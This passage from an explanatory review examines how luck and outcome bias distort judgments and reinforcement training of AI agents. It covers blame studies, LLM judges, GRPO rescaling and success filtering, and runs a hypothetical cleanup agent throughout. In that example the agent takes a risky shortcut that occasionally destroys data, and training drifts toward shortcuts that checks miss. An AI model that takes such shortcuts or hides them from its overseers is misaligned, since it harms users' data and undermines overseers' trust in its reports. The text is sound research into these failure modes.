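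Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. Adding the developer to the story lowered participants' causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. Every version ended in financial losses, so the study measured whom people blame after a bad result and did not test whether a good result would have removed that blame.

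These participants blamed the AI more than its user in two of the three versions, whereas Stuart and Kneer's participants generally blamed the robot less than the employee. The comparisons differ because the AI and the user in the hacking story contributed to the same harm and participants rated them together, while each reader of the farm story saw only one agent. Carro and Lagnado describe earlier research as mixed too. People blamed self-driving systems more than humans, but in healthcare they judged the two about equally.

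People who work with AI advisers can also draw the wrong conclusions from results. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense and the other how many to use for attack. Players changed their strategy more after a bad score than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the bad score, and tended to blame one of the advisers.

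Scores in this game were a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because the fully trained advisers appeared in the medium and hard games and the poorly trained ones in the easy games. A player could get good advice and still lose. The sample was small, but a manager who runs several agents on one job has the same problem when the job fails, because the failure is a poor guide to how well each agent worked.

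### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, because a model is cheaper than a person and can read many more transcripts. A grader that reads a whole transcript usually learns how the run ended.

In an early test in 2024, Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight and legal responsibility with language models and found that knowing the result affected the models much more than it affected people, according to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of lessons that models write about earlier runs. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. The models in both studies are old by now.

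Toubia and colleagues found no outcome bias when they had GPT-4.1-mini imitate their participants. They gave the model a participant's answers to other survey questions and asked it to answer the surgery question as that person would. The model rated the decision between "correct" and "clearly correct" whether the operation succeeded or failed.

This is poor evidence that model judges are immune to outcome bias. The ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for a difference. The imitated answers also seem to reflect more trust in medicine than people have. About 45 percent of the human participants refused a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk of death, compared with only 4 percent of the imitations. The model was also predicting somebody else's answer rather than grading a decision.

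More recently, Matsuura and colleagues showed models complete clinical timelines, and their judgments shifted in a way that suggests hindsight. Nakayashiki also mentions this work, and evidence that models explain a failure differently depending on whether they are in the role of actor or observer. If so, a model that grades its own runs may make different mistakes from one that grades another model's.

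Judges of AI agents can also overlook bad steps in runs that end well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a finding by Mohammadi that judges noticed only 45 percent of the defects in an agent's run when its final answer was correct. A judge that missed bad decisions at this rate would pass more than half of the shortcuts that happened to do no harm. The figure does not show that the correct answer caused the judges to miss the defects, since some may simply be hard to see. Showing that would take a comparison with runs whose final answer was wrong. *trajectory-judge* (2026) therefore asks a more basic question, whether an ordinary model judge can detect faults in the process that leave the final reply unchanged.

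A judge that can check the facts itself may still defer to someone else's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that examined the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had received a false cue from a supposed expert who had already screened the run. It scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. This is a single example, and the cue was a verdict rather than a result, but it gives some reason to doubt that access to the evidence would protect a judge from a misleading result.

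### Telling a judge to ignore the result, or hiding it

A developer who wants a fair judge could tell it to ignore the result, or could keep the result from it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed an experiment that separates the two. The main run used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked models for a probability under four conditions:

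1. The prompt does not reveal what happened.
2. The prompt reveals the outcome, but tells the model to set it aside and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone.
3. The prompt reveals the outcome and asks for the same reconstruction, without telling the model to set the outcome aside.
4. The prompt reveals the outcome and then repeats the original question.

If a model gives a probability of 30 percent when it is not given the outcome and 45 percent when it is given the outcome but told to ignore it, the remaining hindsight shift is 15 percentage points. The difference between conditions 2 and 3 measures how much the instruction helps. In condition 4, the right answer is close to 100 percent because the event has already happened.

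Jhang ran this and four other bias experiments on several recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 45 tests fixed in advance across the five experiments, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as worth attention. In condition 4, the open model gpt-oss-120b made more errors when confirming events that the prompt had just reported. A model that makes this error is neglecting a result, which is nearly the opposite of hindsight bias.

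Any confirmed hindsight shifts were therefore not large by Jhang's standard. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were not all given the same tests, and the situations come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. The situations were also short and simple, while a judge of agents may have to weigh a long transcript in which the result explains much of what came before.

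Evidence about other biases is less encouraging. Lou and Sun found that a number in the question pulled stronger GPT models' estimates towards it even when the prompt told them to ignore it. In Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to take sides in a dispute between the user and somebody else. Some prompts told the model to ignore that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. For comparison, a blinded model saw both sides without learning which was the user's. Christian and Mazor report that the instructions failed to remove the models' biases and sometimes made them worse, but that letting a model consult a blinded copy of itself made its answers fairer.

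These experiments concern favoritism and discrimination, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of knowing a result. Still, the most plausible conclusion is that hiding a result is safer than asking a judge to disregard it. Fischhoff's readers had similar trouble disregarding a result when asked to. But a developer can start a fresh copy of a model that has never seen the result, which is impossible with a person who already knows it.

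Hiding the result works only if the rest of the record does not reveal it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits tests in which an AI agent reads about a patient, orders examinations and commits to a diagnosis. The case descriptions often come from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Five checks found no sign that the diagnosis had leaked into the simulated laboratory results, and hindsight came in mainly through the case descriptions. The audit could set only an upper limit on how much hindsight there was, because the hospital data include no patient history recorded at the bedside at the time.

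An incident summary of the cleanup could have the same problem. Someone who writes it after the loss may say that the agent ran a dangerous command without adequate checks, and a judge can guess the result from that wording even if the summary leaves it out. A log of commands recorded during the run doesn't have this problem. But if the log is incomplete, hiding the result deprives the judge of evidence about what the agent did.

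### How these ratings reach training

When developers train a model on human preferences, raters usually compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model to predict these choices and use its predictions as scores in reinforcement learning. If the raters favored attempts that succeeded by luck, the reward model will probably give higher scores to the kind of behavior that produces them.

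Suppose raters compare a careful cleanup with a shortcut and see only how each ended. In 88.2 percent of pairs, both finish in time with the needed data intact, so the raters have no reason to prefer either. In 9.8 percent, the careful cleanup ends late and the shortcut succeeds, so they choose the shortcut. In the remaining 2 percent, the shortcut destroys data, so they choose the careful cleanup. When they have a preference, they therefore choose the shortcut about five times as often as the careful cleanup.

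These raters may know that destroying data is far worse than finishing late, but they can't record how much worse by choosing between two runs or giving a pass mark.

Raters who also read the transcripts would do much better, even if they had some outcome bias. Suppose they would rate the careful route 2 points above the shortcut without knowing the result, but give any run 3 extra points for finishing in time. They would still choose a shortcut that finished in time over a careful run that finished late, but they would choose the careful run in the other 90.2 percent of pairs. If finishing in time were worth less than 2 points to them, they would choose the careful run every time. How much outcome bias harms training therefore depends on how large it is compared with the difference in quality that raters can see.

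Replacing the raters with a model judge would make the choices more consistent, but not necessarily fairer. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites large evaluations by Norman and colleagues in which judges were systematically biased even though their agreement with their own earlier verdicts exceeded 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Asking such a judge to decide again mostly repeats the bias.

Stuart and Kneer warn about using blame as feedback to train robots. If people really do blame a robot less when it causes harm than when its risky action happens to cause no harm, training could gradually teach it to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of hurting someone.

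## Whether luck averages out in reinforcement learning

Suppose the developers have avoided the problems with raters and judges, and the score comes directly from the state of the data store, with 1 for a finished cleanup, 0 for a late one and −100 for destroyed data. Each run's score still depends on luck, and reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen the shortcut after 98 of every 100 shortcut runs. What the agent learns depends on whether the other 2 runs outweigh those 98. They do, on average, in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, but they may not in the form that developers often use for language models.

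### The policy gradient

An agent's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible actions in each situation. Policy gradient methods estimate how to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that its average score rises. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give the standard formula, which for a single decision comes down to this:

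direction of change = average over runs of (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, and π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave that action. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of parameter change that would raise this probability fastest. The run's score is r, and b is a baseline, typically the average score in that situation. The update makes the action more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below it. The difference r − b estimates the action's advantage and scales the update. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the action, and a good choice reduces noise without changing the update's average direction.

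Suppose the cleanup agent now takes each route half the time, so its average score is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × (−1.02) = −0.06. Suppose also that a single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes the shortcut more likely. With the standard way of turning a parameter into a probability, the last factor is +0.5 for a shortcut run and −0.5 for a careful run.

| Run | Share of runs | Score minus baseline | Push toward the shortcut |
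|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut finishes | 49% | 1.06 | +0.53 |
| Shortcut destroys data | 1% | −99.94 | −49.97 |
| Careful route finishes | 45% | 1.06 | −0.53 |
| Careful route ends late | 5% | 0.06 | −0.03 |

A lucky shortcut run pushes the agent toward the shortcut as hard as a successful careful run pushes it away. But the weighted average of the four pushes is −0.48, so training discourages the shortcut on average, because the one run in a hundred that destroys data has a push about 94 times as strong as that of a lucky run.

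Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, which means it is right on average but not every time. A batch of 100 runs contains no destroyed data about 37 percent of the time, and such a batch will usually favor the shortcut. The average also describes only the agent's current policy. If a series of lucky batches raised the probability of the shortcut to 99 percent, the average push would still be toward the careful route, but it would be only 0.99 × 0.01 × 1.92 = 0.019, about 25 times weaker than before, because the agent would rarely take the careful route and there would be little to compare the shortcut with.

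Trainers also need a baseline. Some methods train a second model to predict the score. Group-relative training has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average score. The best-known example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe as the main method for training on tasks that a program can check. They show that subtracting the group's average, which includes the run being scored, gives the same advantages as subtracting the average of the other runs, except that all of them are multiplied by the same factor, which is 7/8 in a group of eight. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this, so subtracting the group's average does not stop luck from averaging out.

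If every run in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44 percent of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates.

### One success in one try

GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage. An extension, GiGPO, compares the actions taken when several runs of the same task reach the same situation. This gives credit to individual steps, but each comparison may rest on very few tries.

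*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a situation from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Eight runs reach the same point. Seven take one action, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes a different action and also succeeds. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the average score is 7/8 = 0.875, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is √(0.875 × 0.125) = 0.33. GiGPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation.

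- The rare action gets (1 − 0.875) / 0.33 = +0.38.
- The frequent action gets (6/7 − 0.875) / 0.33 = −0.05 on average.

GiGPO therefore rewards an action that succeeded in its only try and slightly discourages one that worked six times out of seven. Li and colleagues show that a worse action can often receive more credit this way, but their calculation of the expected over-reward counts only the cases where the rare action succeeds. If it had failed, the group would have had six successes and two failures, and the rare action would have received −1.73. Suppose its true chance of success is 50 percent and the frequent action's record stays at 6 of 7. Its average credit is 0.5 × 0.38 − 0.5 × 1.73 = −0.68, so training discourages it on average. The average is positive only if the rare action's true chance is above about 82 percent, a little below the frequent action's record of 86 percent.

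The damage in this example is therefore mostly noise, with only a little bias. The noise may still matter a good deal, because trainers update the model after each batch, before the noise has averaged out. Li and colleagues found that lopsided situations like this one rose from 9 to 28 percent during training, since a better agent chooses certain actions most of the time and tries the others only occasionally.

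Their method, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), makes two corrections. First, it pools the runs that took the same action and moves each action's average score toward the overall average, by more if there were fewer tries. An action with n tries counts as if it had two extra tries at the overall average:

adjusted score = (n × action's average + 2 × overall average) / (n + 2)

The rare action's score falls from 1 to (1 + 1.75) / 3 = 0.917, and the frequent action's rises from 0.857 to (6 + 1.75) / 9 = 0.861, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.143 to 0.056. But ECPO then divides by the standard deviation of the adjusted scores, which has also shrunk, so the rare action still gets a credit of +1.34, compared with +0.38 under GiGPO.

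The second correction is a reliability weight, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between actions rather than between runs that took the same action. In this example the variation between actions is 0.0022 and the variation within them is 0.107, so the weight is 0.0022 / (0.0022 + 0.107), or about 0.02. A further factor for the number of runs is almost exactly 1. Multiplying the lucky action's credit by 0.02 nearly removes it.

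| Credit for the step | Frequent action, 6 of 7 | Rare action, 1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | −0.05 | +0.38 |
| Pooled by action, not adjusted | −0.20 | +1.40 |
| Pooled and adjusted | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| Adjusted, times the weight of 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Adjusted, times a minimum weight of 0.5 | −0.22 | +0.67 |

The last row matters because Li and colleagues state in an appendix that their experiments used a minimum weight of 0.5 for situations that passed some basic checks, including that the situation came at least seven steps into the run. In a situation like the one in their example, the lucky action would therefore have received no step credit or about 0.67, and 0.67 is more than GiGPO gives it.

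The weight also fails when there is very little evidence. If two runs reach the same situation, take different actions, and one succeeds while the other fails, each action has been tried only once, so there is no variation within either action. All the variation then appears to come from the choice of action, and the weight is 0.76.

ECPO nevertheless did better than GiGPO in the experiments. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, averaged over three training runs. The experiments used two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

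| Model and test | GRPO | GiGPO | ECPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 52.6% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.4% | 74.7% |

The gains for the smaller model are substantial, but those for the larger model are 1.1 and 2.3 points, about as much as the results varied between training runs. On ALFWorld, the smaller model also gained 4.7 points with groups of four and 3.9 with groups of ten, so larger groups alone did not close the gap. Performance on one type of ALFWorld task fell from 91.7 to 81.7 percent.

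It is less clear that ECPO works for the reason Li and colleagues give. Each correction on its own raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score by a little over 2 points, even the first, which rescaling undoes in their example. They report that the first correction reduced the spread of step credits by 28 to 40 percent during training, and take this as evidence that it keeps lucky actions from getting too much credit. But in their example, the spread falls by about 41 percent even though the lucky action's credit rises. It falls because GiGPO gives the frequent action's one failed run a credit of −2.65, while ECPO gives each of that action's seven runs −0.45. Much of the benefit may therefore come from punishing a good action less heavily for one bad result.

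### What dividing by the spread does to a disaster

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose seven runs out of eight get the same score and the eighth scores lower by L points. The group's average is then L/8 below the seven, so the low run is 7L/8 below the average. The standard deviation, if one divides by 7 as statisticians usually do for a sample, is L/√8. The low run's rescaled advantage is

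−(7L/8) / (L/√8) = −7/√8 = −2.47

and each of the other seven gets +0.35. L cancels out, so an agent that finished late and an agent that destroyed all its customers' records would get the same −2.47. (Some programs divide by 8 instead, which makes it −2.65.)

For each group of four careful and four shortcut runs, we can subtract the careful runs' average from the shortcut runs' average, first using raw scores and then using rescaled advantages. A positive difference favors the shortcut.

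| What happened in the group | Share of groups | Shortcut's lead, raw | Shortcut's lead, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight runs finish | 60.5% | 0 | 0 |
| No data lost, at least one careful run late | 31.7% | +0.29 | +0.77 |
| At least one shortcut destroys data | 7.8% | −25.9 | −0.72 |
| Average over all groups | 100% | −1.92 | +0.19 |

Raw scores favor the careful route by 1.92 (an expected score of 0.90 versus −1.02), but rescaled advantages favor the shortcut by about 0.19. Averaging over more groups doesn't remove this bias, because rescaling shrinks each disaster to roughly the size of a missed deadline, and missed deadlines are more common. Raising the penalty for lost data from 100 points to a million would hardly change the 0.19.

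This illustration uses invented odds, a fixed split of four and four, and an agent that makes only one choice. A different mix of routes would give somewhat different numbers. But the result doesn't require groups as small as eight. By the same calculation, the shortcut still leads by about 0.19 in groups of 32, and its lead disappears only in groups of roughly 100. Nearly every group larger than that contains a disaster or two, and the careful route does better. Bay and Yearick note that trainers often pick a group size of 8 or 16 by convention.

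*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two runs per group, rescaling keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Training on pairs of one careful and one shortcut run would then repeat the choices of raters who see only how each run ended, and the shortcut would win about five times as often as it lost. The distortion in larger groups has no simple formula and doesn't shrink steadily as groups grow. In that study's calculations for a reward that favored varied answers, rescaling moved the result of training by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models with 9 billion parameters trained on groups of four and eight ended within 0.01 of the predictions.

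Bereket and Leskovec measured the same kind of harm when outcomes are random. They trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and scored each answer by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, stating the true probability gets the best average score. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate of "yes", they compared GRPO with two methods that don't rescale and with a version of GRPO without the division. Models trained with standard GRPO gave the highest probability allowed, 99 percent, whenever the true rate was above one half, and the lowest, 1 percent, whenever it was below.

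They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of single genes in cells. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the events occur.

| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
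| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| The two other methods | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0.040 and 0.038 |

All the models were about equally accurate at putting the probability on the right side of 50 percent, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the problem.

GRPO made the models overconfident because of how it rescales scores. Suppose an event happens 70 percent of the time, and a group contains one answer of 70 percent and one of 99 percent. When the event happens, the 99 percent answer scores better by 0.35. When it doesn't, that answer scores worse by 3.40. On average, the 70 percent answer is ahead by 0.78. But if rescaling keeps only the sign of the difference, the 99 percent answer gets the higher reward in 70 percent of groups, so training favors it. The same thing happened with the cleanup, where the rare, large loss was destroyed data.

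When a checker marks answers only right or wrong, rescaling does less harm. Bay and Yearick explain that in large groups it makes GRPO raise 2 × arcsin √p, where p is the success rate, instead of p itself. This quantity always rises with p, so the better of two ways of doing a single task stays better, but the relative weight of different tasks changes. An improvement of one percentage point counts about 3.6 times as much on a task the agent already completes 98 percent of the time as on one it completes half the time. But the cleanup needs a score that separates a late finish from lost data, and a right-or-wrong mark can't do that.

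Some trainers discard every group whose scores are all the same. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this biases the advantages in the remaining groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the bias but doesn't remove it. For example, if an agent solves a task 90 percent of the time, a correct run in a group of eight scores on average 0.09 above its group's average. Once the all-correct groups are discarded, that figure rises to 0.17.

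A trainer can leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Doing so restored the calibration of Bereket and Leskovec's models. The division stops one extreme score from dominating an update, but in the cleanup that score is the only record of how bad the harm was.

### Unlucky good runs

Luck can also count against an agent that did nothing wrong. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, considers eight runs that all complete their task correctly, with a grader that wrongly fails 10 percent of correct runs. The grader fails some but not all of the runs in 57 percent of such groups. If it fails just one, that run gets −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35, even though their work was no better.

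Something similar can happen within a single run, because GRPO gives all its calls the same advantage, including retries after a failed tool call. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) points out that if the run fails while others in its group succeed, sound retries get the same negative advantage as the failed call, even if they worked. Across the models studied, retries were more common in runs that ended with a wrong answer.

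This need not teach an agent to give up, because the effect depends on how retrying compares with giving up. Suppose that after a failed call, retrying leads to success in 60 percent of runs and giving up in none, while the group's average score is 0.9. Retrying then gets an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and giving up gets −0.9. Because giving up is worse, the policy gradient raises the probability of retrying on average, even though both advantages are negative. Noise is again the problem. If the agent nearly always retries, almost every update after a failed call comes from a retry, and the comparison depends on the rare runs in which the agent gives up.

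Sakib measured how much of the variation in scores comes from such events. The luck share is the part of the variation that comes from chance events in the environment and not from the agent's own choices. To estimate it, Sakib ran the agent on 16 tasks, each under eight different schedules of chance events and eight times under each schedule. If the scores differ between schedules but not within them, the luck share is 1. If the average score is the same under every schedule, it is 0. As a formula,

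luck share = variance between schedules / (variance between schedules + variance within schedules)

Sakib warns that the rest of the variation isn't pure skill, because a choice may matter only under some schedules. In the cleanup example, suppose chance settles beforehand whether the broad delete command would delete a needed file and whether the careful route would run late, and the agent takes each route half the time. The luck share is then about 0.50. Nearly all of the remaining variation comes from the few cases where the command would delete the file, so the agent's choice decides whether the data survives.

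In Sakib's experiments, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 handled customers' orders, refunds and deliveries in a simulated back office with 13 tools. A quarter of the tool calls that could go wrong did. Some returned an error that might clear on the next try, some hit a temporary limit, and others returned out-of-date or incomplete information. The luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training and between 0.44 and 0.53 after it. It may have risen because a trained agent behaves more consistently, so chance accounts for more of the remaining variation.

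These figures can't show how much luck there is in AI training generally. Sakib chose the mixture of faults so that luck would matter appreciably. The first version of the simulator, which Sakib changed after several defects came to light, gave a luck share of only 0.03.

If luck makes runs hard to compare, a trainer who controls the environment can give every run in a group the same luck. Sakib calls these paired rollouts. All eight runs in a paired group had the same schedule, so if two runs made the same request for the same record for the first time, the tool failed for both or for neither. The runs could still go differently because the agent's choices varied. Pairing removes the luck share from the variance of the difference between two runs' scores. With a luck share of 0.5, pairing halves that variance, so a trainer without pairing would need twice as many comparisons for the same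 precision.

Comparing scores more precisely does not always make the update less noisy. Sakib gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, and a grader fails 10 percent of correct answers. Pairing reduces the variance of score differences by 9 percent but makes the variance of the update 2.2 times as large. In a paired group, the grader's error affects all the correct runs at once, so the group contributes nothing to the update. In the back office, pairing reduced the variance of the update at all eight points in training where Sakib measured it, by 21 to 30 percent for grading errors and 40 to 63 percent for tool faults. These measurements left out the division by the standard deviation. With that division and a weighting of the runs included, pairing reduced the variance in 15 of 16 comparisons.

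Sakib trained agents with and without pairing, three times for each combination of design and type of noise. Sakib registered the criteria for success beforehand, but discloses that one of the 14 training runs, a pilot, was already complete by then. To meet the main criterion, pairing had to improve success, averaged over the whole course of training, in all three matched comparisons and by a mean of at least 0.03.

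| | Tool faults | Grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the course of training | +0.037 | +0.003 |
| Gain in each comparison | +0.054, −0.002, +0.059 | +0.001, +0.020, −0.013 |
| Registered criterion | Missed | Missed |
| Success at the end, paired | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Success at the end, unpaired | 61.8% | 88.0% |

Under tool faults, pairing missed the criterion because of a single small loss, but the paired agents finished ahead in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Pairing also passed a registered test of recovery from failed calls, with a gain of 5.4 points (95 percent interval −1.0 to +12.2). Under grading errors, pairing showed no clear benefit. Sakib also repeated one of the paired runs with the same settings on a different type of computer chip, and its average success over training was 0.902 instead of 0.852. The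 chip may not have caused the difference, but this gap of 0.05 between two runs of the same design is larger than either average gain from pairing.

Pairing also has a drawback, because an outage that makes one run fail will often make all eight fail. Under tool faults, just over half of the paired groups had eight identical scores and so contributed nothing, compared with about 13 percent of the unpaired groups.

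Pairing would not correct the effect of rescaling in the cleanup example either. Suppose the eight runs in each group have the same luck, so that in 2 percent of groups every shortcut destroys data, and in 10 percent every careful run ends late. The shortcut then scores higher in 9.8 percent of groups and lower in 2 percent, and rescaling makes the gap the same size in both cases. The shortcut's average lead is about 0.15, only slightly less than without pairing.

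## Training data that keep successes, drop failures and miss rare harms

GRPO can penalize a disaster as lightly as a missed deadline, but it still counts the disaster as a bad run. Developers also use a simpler training method that leaves bad runs out altogether. They let a language model attempt many tasks, keep the successful attempts, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning and identifies many uses of it. STaR, a method for improving reasoning, trains a model on its own explanations when they led to the right answer. DeepSeek used the same approach to stabilize the reinforcement learning of its model R1, and robotics researchers filter recorded attempts with programs that detect success.

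### Copying only the runs that worked

Suppose the developers of the cleanup agent keep every run that finishes in time and discard the rest. Bayes' rule gives each route's share of the runs they keep:

new share = old share × the route's success rate / the average success rate

If the agent starts by taking each route half the time, its average success rate is 0.94, and the shortcut makes up 0.5 × 0.98 / 0.94 = 52.1 percent of the kept runs. An agent that imitates those runs perfectly will take the shortcut 52.1 percent of the time. If the developers repeat the process with new runs, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09.

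| Rounds | Odds of the shortcut | Shortcut's share | Runs that finish in time | Runs that destroy data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 94.0% | 1.0% | −0.06 |
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 95.6% | 1.4% | −0.45 |
| 30 | 13 to 1 | 93% | 97.4% | 1.9% | −0.88 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would see it rise in every round, while the average score fell and data losses nearly doubled. Because the developers discard the runs that destroyed data along with the late ones, those runs never train the agent to avoid the shortcut. Destroying data removes one example of the shortcut for the agent to imitate, just as finishing late removes one example of the careful route.

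*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for a method that weights every run by its score. It proves that repeating the update leads to the best option, as long as scores are positive and the learner can represent any policy exactly. If the score records only whether the cleanup finished, the best option by that score is the shortcut. A shortcut that starts out rare spreads slowly, taking 54 rounds to grow from a 1 percent share to half.

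Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the rate of whatever counts as success, though it may barely raise it. If two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and the agent starts by choosing them equally, one round raises its success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible gain. He also shows that the first training step on successful runs points in the same direction as a policy gradient step with scores of 0 and 1. So the cleanup agent goes wrong because a score of 0 or 1 doesn't reflect how bad a loss is, and policy gradient training with the same scores would go wrong too.

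In a method Russo describes, the developers convert the real scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and keep each run with a probability equal to its converted score. In the cleanup, destroyed data becomes 0, a late finish 0.99 and a finish in time 1. The careful route then averages 0.999 and the shortcut 0.980, so the odds of the shortcut fall by about 2 percent each round. This is the right direction, but halving the odds takes 36 rounds. The developers also have to know the worst possible score in advance, and Štrupl and colleagues mention the same drawback in their own method. If a loss could subtract 10,000 points, the scale would have to include it, and the difference between a late finish and one in time would almost disappear.

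Developers often use a cutoff instead and keep the runs that score above it. Russo tests this on 100 options. Ninety-nine average 0.5, with results mostly near 0 or 1, and one reliably scores about 0.9. A fairly high cutoff picks out the reliable option better than the faithful conversion does. A cutoff that is too high favors the volatile options, which sometimes score close to 1, and makes the average result worse than before. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general problem that selecting for high scores favors actions with a good best case over actions with a good average when results depend on chance.

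### Asking for a high score

Some systems learn from both good and bad runs and select for success only when someone uses them. The best known, the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the score the run went on to get. When a user asks for a high score, the system takes the actions that usually preceded one in its training data.

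*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gave an early account of how training a system to produce a requested score fails when scores depend on chance. Its simplest example has three actions. The first always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is a gamble that never pays exactly 1. If the training data contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that scored 1 came from the second action. A system asked for a score of 1 will therefore take that losing gamble a third of the time, and will average 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17. More data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of that one-third share more precise.

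The cleanup agent would do the same. If asked for a score of 1, it would take the shortcut 52.1 percent of the time and score −0.10 on average, slightly worse than the −0.06 average of the runs it learned from.

Paster and colleagues also used a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the player wins by making a tile worth 128. The Decision Transformer won at most 57 percent of games, and training it on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5 percent of them did not improve its results. Their own method, ESPER, won 81 percent. It groups runs by what the agent did, in a way that gives no information about chance events, and replaces each run's score with its group's average. In the cleanup, every shortcut run would count as −1.02, including the lucky ones, and every careful run as 0.90. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its training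 is sensitive to its settings.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that a similar method may not reach the best policy in a wide class of environments with chance events. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) shows that asking for high scores gives nearly optimal behavior only under stricter assumptions than dynamic programming needs. Dynamic programming is the classical approach, which estimates what each action is worth. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) offers a remedy close to ESPER, in which the system conditions only on what it can control. This method did better in highly random environments but still could not combine the good parts of several mediocre runs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes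 a version that asks for an action with a high estimated value instead of asking for a high score.

### Checking how a run succeeded

Developers can also check what the agent did before deciding whether to keep a run. For the research agent *AREX-2* (2026), developers keep a run only if its final score is high and the agent did not break the task's rules, for example by exposing credentials. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares such filters on agents that learn to train other models. Filtering by results alone gave an overall score of 26.13, and filtering by behavior alone gave 30.66. Filtering by results improved 8 of the 12 test settings, against 7 for behavior, but in 2 settings it left the agent without a single successful training run. The comparison used only one model, so the gap between the two scores may be partly noise, but combining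 the filters gave a much higher score than either alone.

Even a weak behavior check can stop the drift toward the shortcut. If it never rejects careful runs, it needs to reject only about 8 percent of the successful shortcuts, because 0.92 × 0.98 is roughly 0.90. A check that rejected 45 percent of them, the rate at which Mohammadi's judges noticed defects, would multiply the odds of the shortcut by 0.60 each round, and after ten rounds they would be about 1 to 170. This assumes that the check misses shortcuts at random. If it always misses the same kind, such as delete commands inside a longer script, imitation will train the agent to favor the shortcuts that its developers can't see.

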